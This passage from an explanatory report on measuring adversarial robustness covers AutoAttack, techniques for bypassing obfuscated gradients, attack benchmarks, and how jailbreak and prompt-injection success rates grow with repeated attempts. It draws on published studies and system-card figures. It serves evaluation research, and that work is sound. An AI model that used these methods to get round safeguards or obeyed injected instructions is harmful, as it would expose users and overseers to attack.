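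An image counts as broken if any of the four succeeds on it. AutoAttack thus takes the per-input worst case before averaging over the images. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, for three of the CIFAR-10 defences that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of about 8/255:

| Attack | Defence 1 | Defence 2 | Defence 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 79.3 | 91.5 |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 89.5 | 40.0 | 56.6 |
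| Auto-PGD, ratio loss | 0.0 | 32.3 | 35.9 |
| FAB | 0.0 | 79.3 | 35.4 |
| Square Attack | 35.8 | 20.4 | 61.3 |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 0.0 | 18.5 | 34.2 |
| Figure in the defence's own paper | 31.4 | 52.4 | 57.2 |

Defence 1 looks nearly invulnerable to one attack but has no robustness against two others. FAB doesn't lower Defence 2's accuracy, and the one attack that doesn't use gradients lowers it the most. Two attacks leave Defence 3 with about the same accuracy but don't succeed on exactly the same images, so using both lowers its accuracy more than using either alone.

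Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8, and one model fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of a result the original evaluators had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

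Those results date from 2020, and many of the defences have since dropped out of use. AutoAttack remains in use, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026) still calls it the de facto standard for robustness benchmarks. AutoAttack's inventors presented it as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore lists each model's best known accuracy beside its AutoAttack result, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes.

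### Attack results err in one direction

A successful attack is its own proof. Anyone can feed the perturbed image to the model and see the score move. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better search might have succeeded. For a model that always gives the same output for the same input, two inequalities follow:

largest shift found ≤ true worst-case shift

measured robust accuracy ≥ true robust accuracy

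More searching can narrow these gaps but never widen them, provided the evaluator keeps the strongest result for each input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) notes that a defender must show that no method of attack works, because an attacker needs only one that does.

The gap between the strongest attack found and the true worst case is usually unknown, but in a few cases a mathematical proof limits how large it can be. One of the handwritten-digit models that Croce and Hein tested has a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32 per cent. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96 per cent, so the true worst case is at most 0.64 percentage points lower. This suggests that AutoAttack came close to the worst case, but only for one model on an easy dataset.

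The error in a comparison between models can go in either direction. If an attack falls 5 points short of the worst case on one model and 40 points short on another, it can rank them in the wrong order. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, used alone, would put Defence 1 at 89.5 per cent robust accuracy and Defence 3 at 56.6 per cent, when the true figures are zero for Defence 1 and at most 34.2 per cent for Defence 3. For the same reason, a defence that only obstructs the attack's search can look the same as one that makes the model more robust.

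The second inequality does not hold for models with a random component. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) points out that such a model may eventually fail on an unchanged image if the evaluator keeps testing it. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time on some image has a 64 per cent chance of at least one error in 20 tries. Counting that error as a successful attack would understate the model's robustness. Croce and Hein avoided most of this effect by choosing, for each image, the attack with the best average result over five runs.

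### How a search fails

The best-known failure is an uninformative gradient. Athalye and colleagues call this "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design, and they describe three causes and a way around each.

Some defences include a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding every pixel to one of a few levels. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero. To get around this, the attacker runs the model forwards with the rounding but leaves it out when computing the gradient backwards. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong each time but good enough over many iterations.

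Other defences randomise the input or the network, so each gradient reflects one random draw. The attacker responds by averaging the gradient over many draws. A third group passes the input through a long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker then rewrites the problem in terms of a different variable, chosen so that the chain has no effect and can be skipped.

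Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference that all claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those seven kept between 0 and 9 per cent accuracy under the new attacks, not counting the adversarial training (training on attacked images) that some of them added. The seventh kept 55 per cent. The other two defences both used adversarial training, and one of them, from Mądry and colleagues, kept 47 per cent. AutoAttack later brought an adversarially trained model from the same group down to 44 per cent, only slightly lower.

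The paper also lists five signs that a search has failed:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker knows more.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation's size fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds successes that the gradient attack missed.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

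Defence 2 in the AutoAttack table shows the second sign, since Square Attack does more damage than any of the three gradient attacks. Nearly all of the handwritten-digit models in Croce and Hein's study also show it, including an adversarially trained one whose accuracy was 90.6 per cent under Auto-PGD and 88.6 per cent under Square Attack. The sign is therefore more a reason to search harder than evidence that the defence is ineffective. The absence of all five signs does not prove that a search succeeded either, and Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every case.

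Using too few steps is easier to detect, because the evaluator can run more and see whether the result changes. In the stochastic-smoothing paper, going from 100 to 1,000 steps of PGD lowered robust accuracy only marginally. But a result that has levelled off can still be well short of the maximum. When Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps with each of seven fixed step sizes, the loss tended to level off below what Auto-PGD reached. Changing the method is therefore more informative than running the same one for longer.

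### The smallest perturbation that works

An evaluator can also fix the outcome and look for the smallest perturbation that produces it, rather than fixing the budget and maximising the shift. For a linear score under ℓ∞, the smallest budget that achieves a shift of t is t divided by the sum of the absolute weights. With the weights of 2, −1 and 0.5, a shift of 0.70 needs a budget of 0.2. For any model, a larger budget never reduces the worst-case shift, so both approaches describe the same relationship between budget and worst-case shift.

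In practice, the outcome measured is nearly always whether the model gives a wrong label. Unlike a score shift, this measure is unaffected by rescaling the model's logits, but it ignores any confidence the model loses before the label changes.

Some attacks adjust the perturbation budget as they run. A version of Auto-PGD in *Adversarial Frontiers* shrinks its budget towards the smallest successful perturbation whenever it has fooled the model, and expands it whenever it hasn't. The size it reports may be larger than the true minimum, because the attack can miss a smaller perturbation that also works, but it is never smaller.

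Suppose an evaluator attacks five images and records the smallest successful perturbation for each, in units of 1/255. The first row takes the best result of many attacks for each image, and the second comes from one attack alone:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of all attacks | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 4.8 |
| One attack | 0 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 15 | 6.2 |

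The model misclassifies image 1 without any perturbation, so its entry is 0. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share of images whose entry is larger than that budget. For the first row, this is 80 per cent at a budget of 0, 60 per cent at 2, 40 per cent at 4, 20 per cent at 8 and zero at 12. Plotting these values against the budget gives the robustness-perturbation curve.

The area under the full curve equals the mean of the entries, here 4.8, because each image adds one-fifth to the curve's height until the budget reaches that image's entry. The area is therefore the per-input worst case averaged over inputs. Two models with equal areas may still differ greatly at the budget that matters to a user.

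A result at a single budget can also mislead because the more robust of two models at one budget may be the less robust at another. *Adversarial Frontiers* ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models by AutoAttack's robust accuracy at ten ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places between budgets. On ImageNet, under ℓ∞, all 10 models moved by at least two places.

### Scoring an attack against the best known result

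Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, used these curves to measure how close an attack comes to the best known result. For each image, they take the smallest successful perturbation that any attack in their collection found. Together these form an ideal attack, whose curve serves as the reference. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this reference curve reaches zero, and let "box" stand for the model's accuracy on unperturbed images times ε₀. Then

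optimality = (box − area under the attack's curve) / (box − area under the reference curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 1, and one that never succeeds within ε₀ scores 0.

In the five-image example, ε₀ is 12, so the box has an area of 0.8 × 12 = 9.6. The reference area is 4.8. The single attack's area is 5.6 rather than 6.2 because the calculation stops at ε₀ and counts the 15 as 12. The attack's optimality is therefore (9.6 − 5.6) / (9.6 − 4.8), or 83 per cent. At a budget of 8, this attack would put the model's robust accuracy at 40 per cent, while the best known figure is 20 per cent.

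Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models, and the more promising ones on four ImageNet models. Each attack was limited to 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. Earlier comparisons often allowed some attacks far more computation than others. The benchmark also kept the best perturbation from each run, whereas many implementations return the last one.

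On CIFAR-10, the best attacks scored 98.4 per cent under ℓ0, 93.2 under ℓ1, 92.9 under ℓ2 and 97.6 under ℓ∞. The best attack under ℓ∞ was Auto-PGD with the targeted ratio loss. No attack reached 100 per cent under any distance, so even the best ones missed smaller perturbations that others in the collection found. The fast gradient sign method scored as low as 62.9 per cent under ℓ∞. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size.

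The choice of software mattered as much as the choice of attack. Auto-PGD scored 90.9 per cent under ℓ1 in its original code and about 26 per cent in a widely used library called ART. ART's version made five random starts by default instead of one, which used up the allowance before the attack had explored smaller budgets. The study also found bugs, including crashes. One implementation of another attack fooled the models on only 43 per cent of CIFAR-10 images even with no limit on the perturbation's size, which is the third warning sign from 2018. An evaluator who used it to test a defence would have overestimated the defence's robustness.

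No attack is best on every image, so *Adversarial Frontiers* combines several into an ensemble, using the same optimality score and a limit on total queries. Its pool holds seven attacks that search for the smallest perturbation, and most can also run from random starts or target particular wrong classes. A greedy procedure starts with an empty ensemble. At each step, it computes how much the ensemble's mean optimality would rise per added query if each attack were given more queries, then makes the change with the largest rise. It stops at 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. In the largest ℓ∞ ensemble, 8,700 of the 12,000 queries went to random restarts.

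The procedure chose its ensembles on 17 models, and the paper then compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others, using 1,000 images per model. The table gives the number of those 13 models on which the 12,000-query ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack:

| Distance | Optimality over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at the standard budget | Mean advantage in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
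| ℓ1 | 13 | 10 | 0.6 points |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 | 1.5 points |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 | −0.2 points |

The third column is the fairer comparison because the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles, which doesn't include AutoAttack, and AutoAttack's own curve is an estimate that joins ten measured budgets with straight lines. At the standard budgets, AutoAttack remains slightly ahead under ℓ∞, the distance that most tested models were built to withstand. Under ℓ2 it can miss more. On one ImageNet model it left robust accuracy at 20.3 per cent, while the ensemble lowered it to 15.5. AutoAttack often used fewer queries, with a range from under 200 to about 7,000 per image depending on the model.

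The paper also scores defences by dividing the area under a model's curve by the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best model tested. Of 20 models tested on CIFAR-10, the one that ranked first under ℓ∞ ranked sixteenth under ℓ2, so a model's score for one kind of perturbation is a poor guide to its score for another.

*Adversarial Frontiers* also suggests a way to save queries. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below an established defence's curve after 12,000, an evaluator can reject the new defence, because more queries would only lower its curve. This works only if the established defence's curve is nearly final. Even then, that curve is only an upper limit, so a new attack that is especially effective against the established defence could reverse the order.

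An optimality of 99 per cent means that an attack comes close to the best result in the pool, which may itself be far from the true worst case. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only white-box gradient attacks, and the paper acknowledges that it can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients. On one such defence, Defence 2 in the AutoAttack table, the best single gradient attack left 32.3 per cent robust accuracy, while Square Attack, which a pool of this kind would omit, left 20.4 per cent.

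## Why does the largest shift found grow with the number of attempts?

The largest shift found tends to grow with the number of attempts, even if the attack and the model stay the same, because a new attempt can raise the maximum but never lower it. A larger maximum can therefore come from a longer search as well as a better one.

### The expected maximum

Let F(y) be the probability that one attempt produces a shift of y or less. If n attempts are independent, the probability that none of them exceeds y is F(y)ⁿ. For example, if each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of exceeding y, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of 10 attempts exceeds it. That chance falls to 37 per cent for 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent for 1,000.

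When the shifts follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected maximum depends only on the mean, the standard deviation and the number of attempts. The table gives distances from the true mean, in standard deviations of a single shift:

| Attempts | Expected average shift | Typical error of the average | Expected largest shift | Typical variation of the largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
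| 10 | 0 | 0.32 | 1.54 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.51 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.03 | 3.24 | 0.35 |

More attempts make the average shift more precise but don't tend to raise or lower it. The expected largest shift keeps rising, though more and more slowly. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts adds about 0.6 to it.

Suppose attack P has an average shift of 0.02 and attack Q has an average shift of zero, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. An evaluator who tries P 10 times can expect a largest shift of about 0.10. An evaluator who tries Q 1,000 times can expect about 0.16, so Q looks stronger despite its lower average. If each attack were tried 10 times, the expected largest shifts would be about 0.10 for P and 0.08 for Q.

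An evaluator who kept every shift can correct for the number of attempts afterwards by averaging the largest shift over all sets of a given smaller size. If five attempts produced shifts of 0.00, 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.12, the largest is 0.12. The average largest shift over the ten possible pairs is 0.068, which is the figure to compare with the largest shift from an attack that had only two attempts.

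Other distributions give different growth. If shifts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected maximum is 0.91 after 10 attempts and 0.99 after 100, after which it can hardly rise. If very large shifts are much more common than under the bell curve, the maximum can grow by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in attempts.

### Attempts that are not independent

A guided search such as gradient descent uses each result to choose the next perturbation, so its later attempts shift the score more than its first, and the maximum rises faster than the table shows. On the linear score discussed earlier, a single gradient step produces a far larger shift than the best of a million random patterns.

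The largest shift grows more slowly when attempts resemble one another. If the shifts of any two attempts have a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum's distance from the mean is √(1 − 0.75), or half, of what it would be for independent attempts. The expected maximum of 100 such attempts is only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, which is lower than that of 10 independent attempts.

Automated tools for attacking AI agents seem to have this problem. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks using other software, and a prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in something the agent reads, such as an email. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model on 560 tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75 per cent of the tasks and collected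 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39 per cent and collected 4,282.

The researchers then retrained the model on each collection and tested both versions with three attacks neither had been trained on. Under the most damaging of these, the version trained on PISmith's larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks and the other version failed on 11. The researchers attributed the difference at least partly to repetition. Both tools tended to reword whatever had already worked, and by the researchers' measure, both stopped producing much that was new early on.

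The test used only 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because simple attacks already succeeded on them, and the gap of 19 to 11 is less than two standard errors. However, the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups they tried.

### Success within k attempts

The same growth affects attack success rates. If an input yields with probability p on each independent attempt, it withstands all k attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

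probability of success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 2 per cent, this is 18 per cent for 10 attempts and 87 per cent for 100. But an average success rate of 2 per cent per attempt doesn't mean that every input has p = 2 per cent. The table shows four sets of inputs with the same average:

| How the inputs differ | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
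| Every input yields 2% of the time | 2% | 18% | 87% | 100% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 4% | 2% | 18% | 76% | 98% |
| A tenth of inputs yield 20% of the time, the rest never | 2% | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| 2% of inputs always yield, the rest never | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |

For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of inputs on which an attack succeeds within k attempts is highest when all inputs are equally vulnerable. It is lowest when the attack always succeeds on some inputs and never on the others. Each input counts only once, however many times the attack succeeds on it, so repetition helps less when successes are concentrated on a few inputs.

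Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined how real inputs differ. They used records of language models attempting 128 mathematics problems and of repeated attempts to make leading AI systems comply with 159 harmful prompts. On each single problem or prompt, the chance of continued failure fell exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average over all of them usually improved much more slowly, following a power law:

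−log(average success within k attempts) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

Once at least one attempt has succeeded on most inputs, the left-hand side is roughly the share of inputs on which every attempt has failed. In the second row of the table, where b is 1, this share falls from 24 per cent after 100 attempts to 2.5 per cent after 1,000. In the first row, it falls from 13 per cent to about two in a billion over the same range.

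Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the power law appears only if the number of inputs with a very small p also follows a power law. The hardest inputs therefore determine how success grows over many attempts. Success against one model, Llama 3 8B, grew faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded against it within the attempts available, so there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the average.

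Such inputs are difficult to measure. If 100 independent attempts on an input all fail, its p could be anywhere from zero to 3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution of p to the whole set of inputs, including those on which no attempt succeeded, and use it to compute the success rate for any k. On simulated data, this estimated the exponent b with about a tenth of the relative error of the usual method, which fits a line to the observed curve.

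### Forecasting rare outcomes

A developer may test a model on a few thousand queries before releasing it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict from a small test how bad the worst query in a much larger set would be. They give each query an elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score:

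ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives three possible shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, which also describes the maximum of normally distributed shifts. Under that assumption, the largest scores lie close to a straight line:

log(share of queries with a score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the worst score among n queries.

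Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks in size by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 for 10,000 and 1.78 for 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or about 1.7 per cent.

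The main experiment used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000, where p was the probability of one fixed harmful answer. The queries asked four language models for dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the true value 72 per cent of the time, rising to 86 per cent for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake here, and the simpler method did so 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the Gumbel method.

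In a smaller experiment that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries and checked whether the answers contained a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were right 75 per cent of the time about whether the worst query would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test, and a real deployment can be far larger. The method also assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as those in the test, and an attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption. Jones and colleagues compare the method with searching for the behaviour directly. An optimised search may find cases too rare to come up in practice, and it may miss others because it covers the wrong inputs or stops too early.

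### Selecting the best from noise

The maximum also grows when no perturbation has any effect, provided the score is noisy. A language model that grades essays may give the same essay a 6 on one run and a 7 on the next. Suppose the measured shift has a standard deviation of 0.5 points and an evaluator tries 100 useless perturbations. The best of them will appear to raise the grade by about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25 points.

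Selection also exaggerates real effects. Suppose the true effects of the 100 perturbations have a standard deviation of 0.25 points, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The measured shifts then have a standard deviation of 0.56, and the largest will be about 1.4 points. On average, only 0.28 points of that is real, because the true effects account for a fifth of the variance.

To correct for this, the evaluator should grade the version with the largest shift again and exclude the grade that led to its selection. They should also grade the unchanged essay again. If they graded it only once and that grade was half a point too low, all 100 shifts were half a point too high. With 25 new grades for each version and a standard deviation of 0.5 for a single grade, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.14. A perturbation with no effect would then produce a difference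 of more than 0.28 points, in either direction, only about 5 per cent of the time.

Retesting the top five perturbations and reporting the best new average brings back a little of the bias, about 0.12 points in this example. Any reusable perturbation also needs to be tested on new inputs, even if it has been regraded on the same essay.

Sometimes the evaluator wants the measurement to include luck. A student who is allowed to submit an essay 100 times and keep the best grade gains 1.25 points, but would gain just as much by resubmitting the essay unchanged. A fair evaluation therefore compares a best-of-100 result with the best of 100 scores for the unchanged input.

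### When two success rates are comparable

That comparison can make an attack look much less impressive. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) applied it to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model comply with a request it should refuse. Chu and colleagues had earlier tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 attempts per request. On one version of Llama 2, the best method succeeded on 88 per cent of the requests, compared with 31 per cent when each request was tried once without a jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated each plain request 50 times, using settings that made the model's answers more random, 83 per cent succeeded. They used a different automated grader, so the 83 and 88 per cent are only roughly comparable.

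They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability and set two conditions for comparing rates. Comparing the underlying probabilities must make sense ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its own probability accurately ("measurement validity").

A comparison by Huang and colleagues fails the first condition. They reported 89 per cent success for their own jailbreak method and 31 per cent for a rival, but they sampled 392 answers per request for their own method and only one for the rival. With their own method, they counted a request as a success if the best of the 392 answers passed. A request that works 1 per cent of the time has a 98 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another.

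They also reran part of the experiment, sampling 49 answers per request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20 per cent under all but the most random settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose as the settings became more random. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given attempt, while others went from almost no chance to a small one, which repeated attempts turned into successes. This is like moving up the table of four cases, where the average stays at 2 per cent while the successes spread over more inputs.

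The second condition fails if the test requests aren't really harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two that broke no rule. The condition also fails if the grader makes mistakes, and more attempts give it more chances to make one. If a grader wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 100, then with 392 attempts at each request it would report a success on 98 per cent of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

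Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that readers usually can't correct for this unless the researchers kept very detailed records. With a log of every attempt on every input, readers can compute the success rate within any number of attempts up to the number run.

### Attempt counts in developers' system cards

In the spring of 2026, VentureBeat compared four developers' system cards, which report how a model was tested, and found that only Anthropic's showed how the success of prompt injections grew with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google and Meta published no such figures.

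Anthropic's figures show how much inputs differ. The last column of the table uses the formula to give the result if every test scenario were equally vulnerable and all attempts were independent:

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Scenarios breached | If all were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, agent tasks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
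| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 13 of 40 (33%) | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 1 of 14 (7%) | 66% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat, and the Opus 5 figures from the model's system card, which Anthropic published in July 2026. All are for models without additional safeguards, except possibly the Opus 4.5 figures.

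Opus 5 has almost the same success rate per attempt in the two settings, but the attacker breached 13 scenarios in one and only one scenario in the other, the computer-use test. All of the roughly 15 successes in 2,800 computer-use attempts came from that scenario. A user whose work resembles it has a serious problem that they could not detect from the average of 0.54 per cent.

The choice of measure can also change which model looks safer. In the coding test with an extra safeguard switched on, attacks succeeded on 0.09 per cent of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.18 per cent against Opus 5. But they succeeded in five scenarios against Sonnet 5 and only four against Opus 5. A difference of one scenario could easily be chance. Anthropic dismisses a rise from 0.39 to 0.43 per cent in another test as noise because it came from one extra success.

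For an external benchmark built with Gray Swan, an AI security company, Anthropic reports how often attacks succeeded within 1 attempt and within 15. The rate rose from 0.2 to 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, and from 3.1 to 20.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate was about fifteen times Opus 5's on a single attempt but ten times within 15 attempts, so the ratio between two models also depends on the number of attempts. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the others may have had some. In September, Anthropic described its newer Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on this benchmark.

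An attempt count is also of little use without the threat model. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reported on a public challenge in which people emailed an assistant running Opus 4.6 and tried to make it reveal a secret. None of the 6,000 attempts succeeded, although 200 attempts per scenario had been enough to breach the same model in most of the computer-use scenarios. The assistant had explicit instructions not to obey emails, and the challengers did not use an attack tool optimised on the test itself.

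People can easily leave out the number of attempts when they repeat a result. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports Gray Swan's finding that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3 per cent of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same percentages as attack success rates but doesn't mention the 15 attacks. A reader could take 94.3 per cent as the chance that a single attack succeeds, but that chance would be about 17 per cent if all the test scenarios were equally vulnerable and the attacks were independent.

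## How do robustness benchmarks combine many attacks into one result?

A robustness benchmark runs several attacks on every model and usually publishes one figure per model so that readers can rank the models. To get that figure, its designers combine the results over attacks and over inputs, and the figure depends on which they combine first.

### Which step comes first

Suppose a model classifies ten images correctly, and each of two attacks fools it on four of them. Robust accuracy is 60 per cent under either attack, so the average over attacks is 60 per cent too. An attacker who can use both attacks breaks every image that at least one of them breaks, and the two success rates don't determine how many images that is:

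| Broken by attack 1 | Broken by attack 2 | Average robust accuracy | Robust accuracy against both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 1–4 | Images 1–4 | 60% | 60% |
| Images 1–4 | Images 3–6 | 60% | 40% |
| Images 1–4 | Images 5–8 | 60% | 20% |

The last column takes the per-input worst case first and averages over the images afterwards. If the two attacks succeeded independently of each other, it would be 36 per cent on average. For m attacks with success rates p₁ to pₘ on the same correctly classified inputs,

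1 − (p₁ + … + pₘ) ≤ robust accuracy against all m ≤ 1 − (largest p)

with zero as the lower limit when the rates add up to more than 1. Ten attacks that each break a tenth of the inputs give an average robust accuracy of 90 per cent, while the robust accuracy against all ten could be anything from 0 to 90 per cent.

The same is true of score shifts. If two attacks each raise the score by 0.50 on 40 per cent of the inputs and leave the rest unchanged, each has an average shift of 0.20. Taking the larger shift on each input and averaging over all inputs gives 0.20 if the attacks affect the same inputs and 0.40 if they affect none in common.

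The AutoAttack table shows how much the result can depend on the way attacks are combined. The four component attacks leave Defence 1 with an average robust accuracy of 31.3 per cent, although two of them reduce it to zero. For Defence 3, the average is 47.3 per cent, the strongest single attack leaves 35.4, and the four together leave 34.2. Readers can work out the average and the strongest single result from a list of success rates, but to work out the combined result they need the outcome of every attack on every input.

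### What DEEPSEC averaged

In *DEEPSEC*, Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented a platform for comparing attacks and defences at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They rewrote many published methods to fit a common interface. The project page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks, half of them targeted, and 13 defences.

Ling and colleagues ran their tests on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). They first trained undefended models, ran each attack on them and stored the resulting adversarial images. They then built the defended models and checked how many of the stored images still fooled these models. For each defence they averaged the accuracy over all the attacks, and marked the defence with the highest average in bold.

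In the same month, Carlini (2019) called the results "fundamentally flawed and misleading" in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*. Carlini, a Google researcher who had co-written the 2018 study of obfuscated gradients, also presented the critique as a poster at the same conference.

He objects to the average because security, unlike ordinary fault tolerance, requires a worst-case analysis. On CIFAR-10, the defence in bold was NAT, a simple form of adversarial training. Under earlier attacks, NAT had been less accurate than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, whichever distance metric limited the perturbation.

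Averaging may not be the only cause of that reversal. According to Carlini, the platform's version of Mądry and colleagues' defence was trained on both clean and attacked images instead of attacked images alone, used too small a network, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This weakened version of the better defence could also have lost to NAT under a worst-case measure.

### An attacker nobody would meet

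The average also combined different threat models. Some attacks limited the ℓ∞ distance, others ℓ2, and one kind limited ℓ0. Carlini explained that a reported robustness of 60 per cent would then mean that an attacker fails 60 per cent of the time if they pick a distance at random, with probabilities he put at 50, 45 and 5 per cent, and then pick a random attack of that kind. No real attacker would do this. The probabilities only reflect how many attacks of each kind the platform included, so adding three more ℓ0 attacks would change every defence's score even if the defences stayed the same.

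Many of the defences also came with a threat model, a description of the attacks they were meant to resist. Mądry and colleagues designed theirs for ℓ∞ budgets of up to about 0.031 on CIFAR-10, but the platform tested it at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 and under other distances. Carlini accepted that evaluators can test a defence outside its threat model, but held that they should say when they do.

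### Replayed attacks

A more basic problem was that the platform tested the defended models only on images made to fool a different model. Carlini described this as a "non-adaptive, black-box, zero-query, and transfer-only" test, although the platform's developers had called it white-box. A defence can pass such a test by merely moving the model's weak spots. Replacing the mean with the worst case for each input would not have fixed the table, because the strongest of 16 attacks aimed at another model may still be far weaker than one aimed at the defended model.

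Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, had already drawn this lesson from a 2017 competition. The attackers couldn't query the models and had to make images to fool as many of them as possible. Brendel and colleagues considered such generic images much easier to defend against than attacks made for one model.

Replaying stored images also distorted the comparison between attacks. One attack in the platform, LLC, takes a single step towards the class that the model considers least likely, while ILLC takes many small steps towards it and is much stronger. The platform kept only the images that had fooled the undefended model, which left 134 of 1,000 for LLC and all 1,000 for ILLC. Against the defence of Mądry and colleagues, LLC succeeded on 39 per cent of its images, or about 52, and ILLC on only 16.3 per cent, or 163. Calculating the rate over an attack's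 own earlier successes favours attacks that rarely succeed, because only the easiest images are counted.

### Sixteen reruns of one attack

Ling and colleagues did not report how much their results varied. Carlini ran their version of the fast gradient sign method 16 times and found an average success rate of 32.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. If a second attack varied as much, the difference between one run of each would have a standard deviation of 9.6 points. Two equally strong attacks would then differ by more than 19 points about one time in twenty. Carlini concluded that many of the platform's comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant.

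The choice of test images cannot explain all of the variation. With 1,000 images drawn at random, a success rate near 33 per cent would vary by only about 1.5 points from run to run, so an error bar calculated from the number of images alone would have been less than a quarter of the right size.

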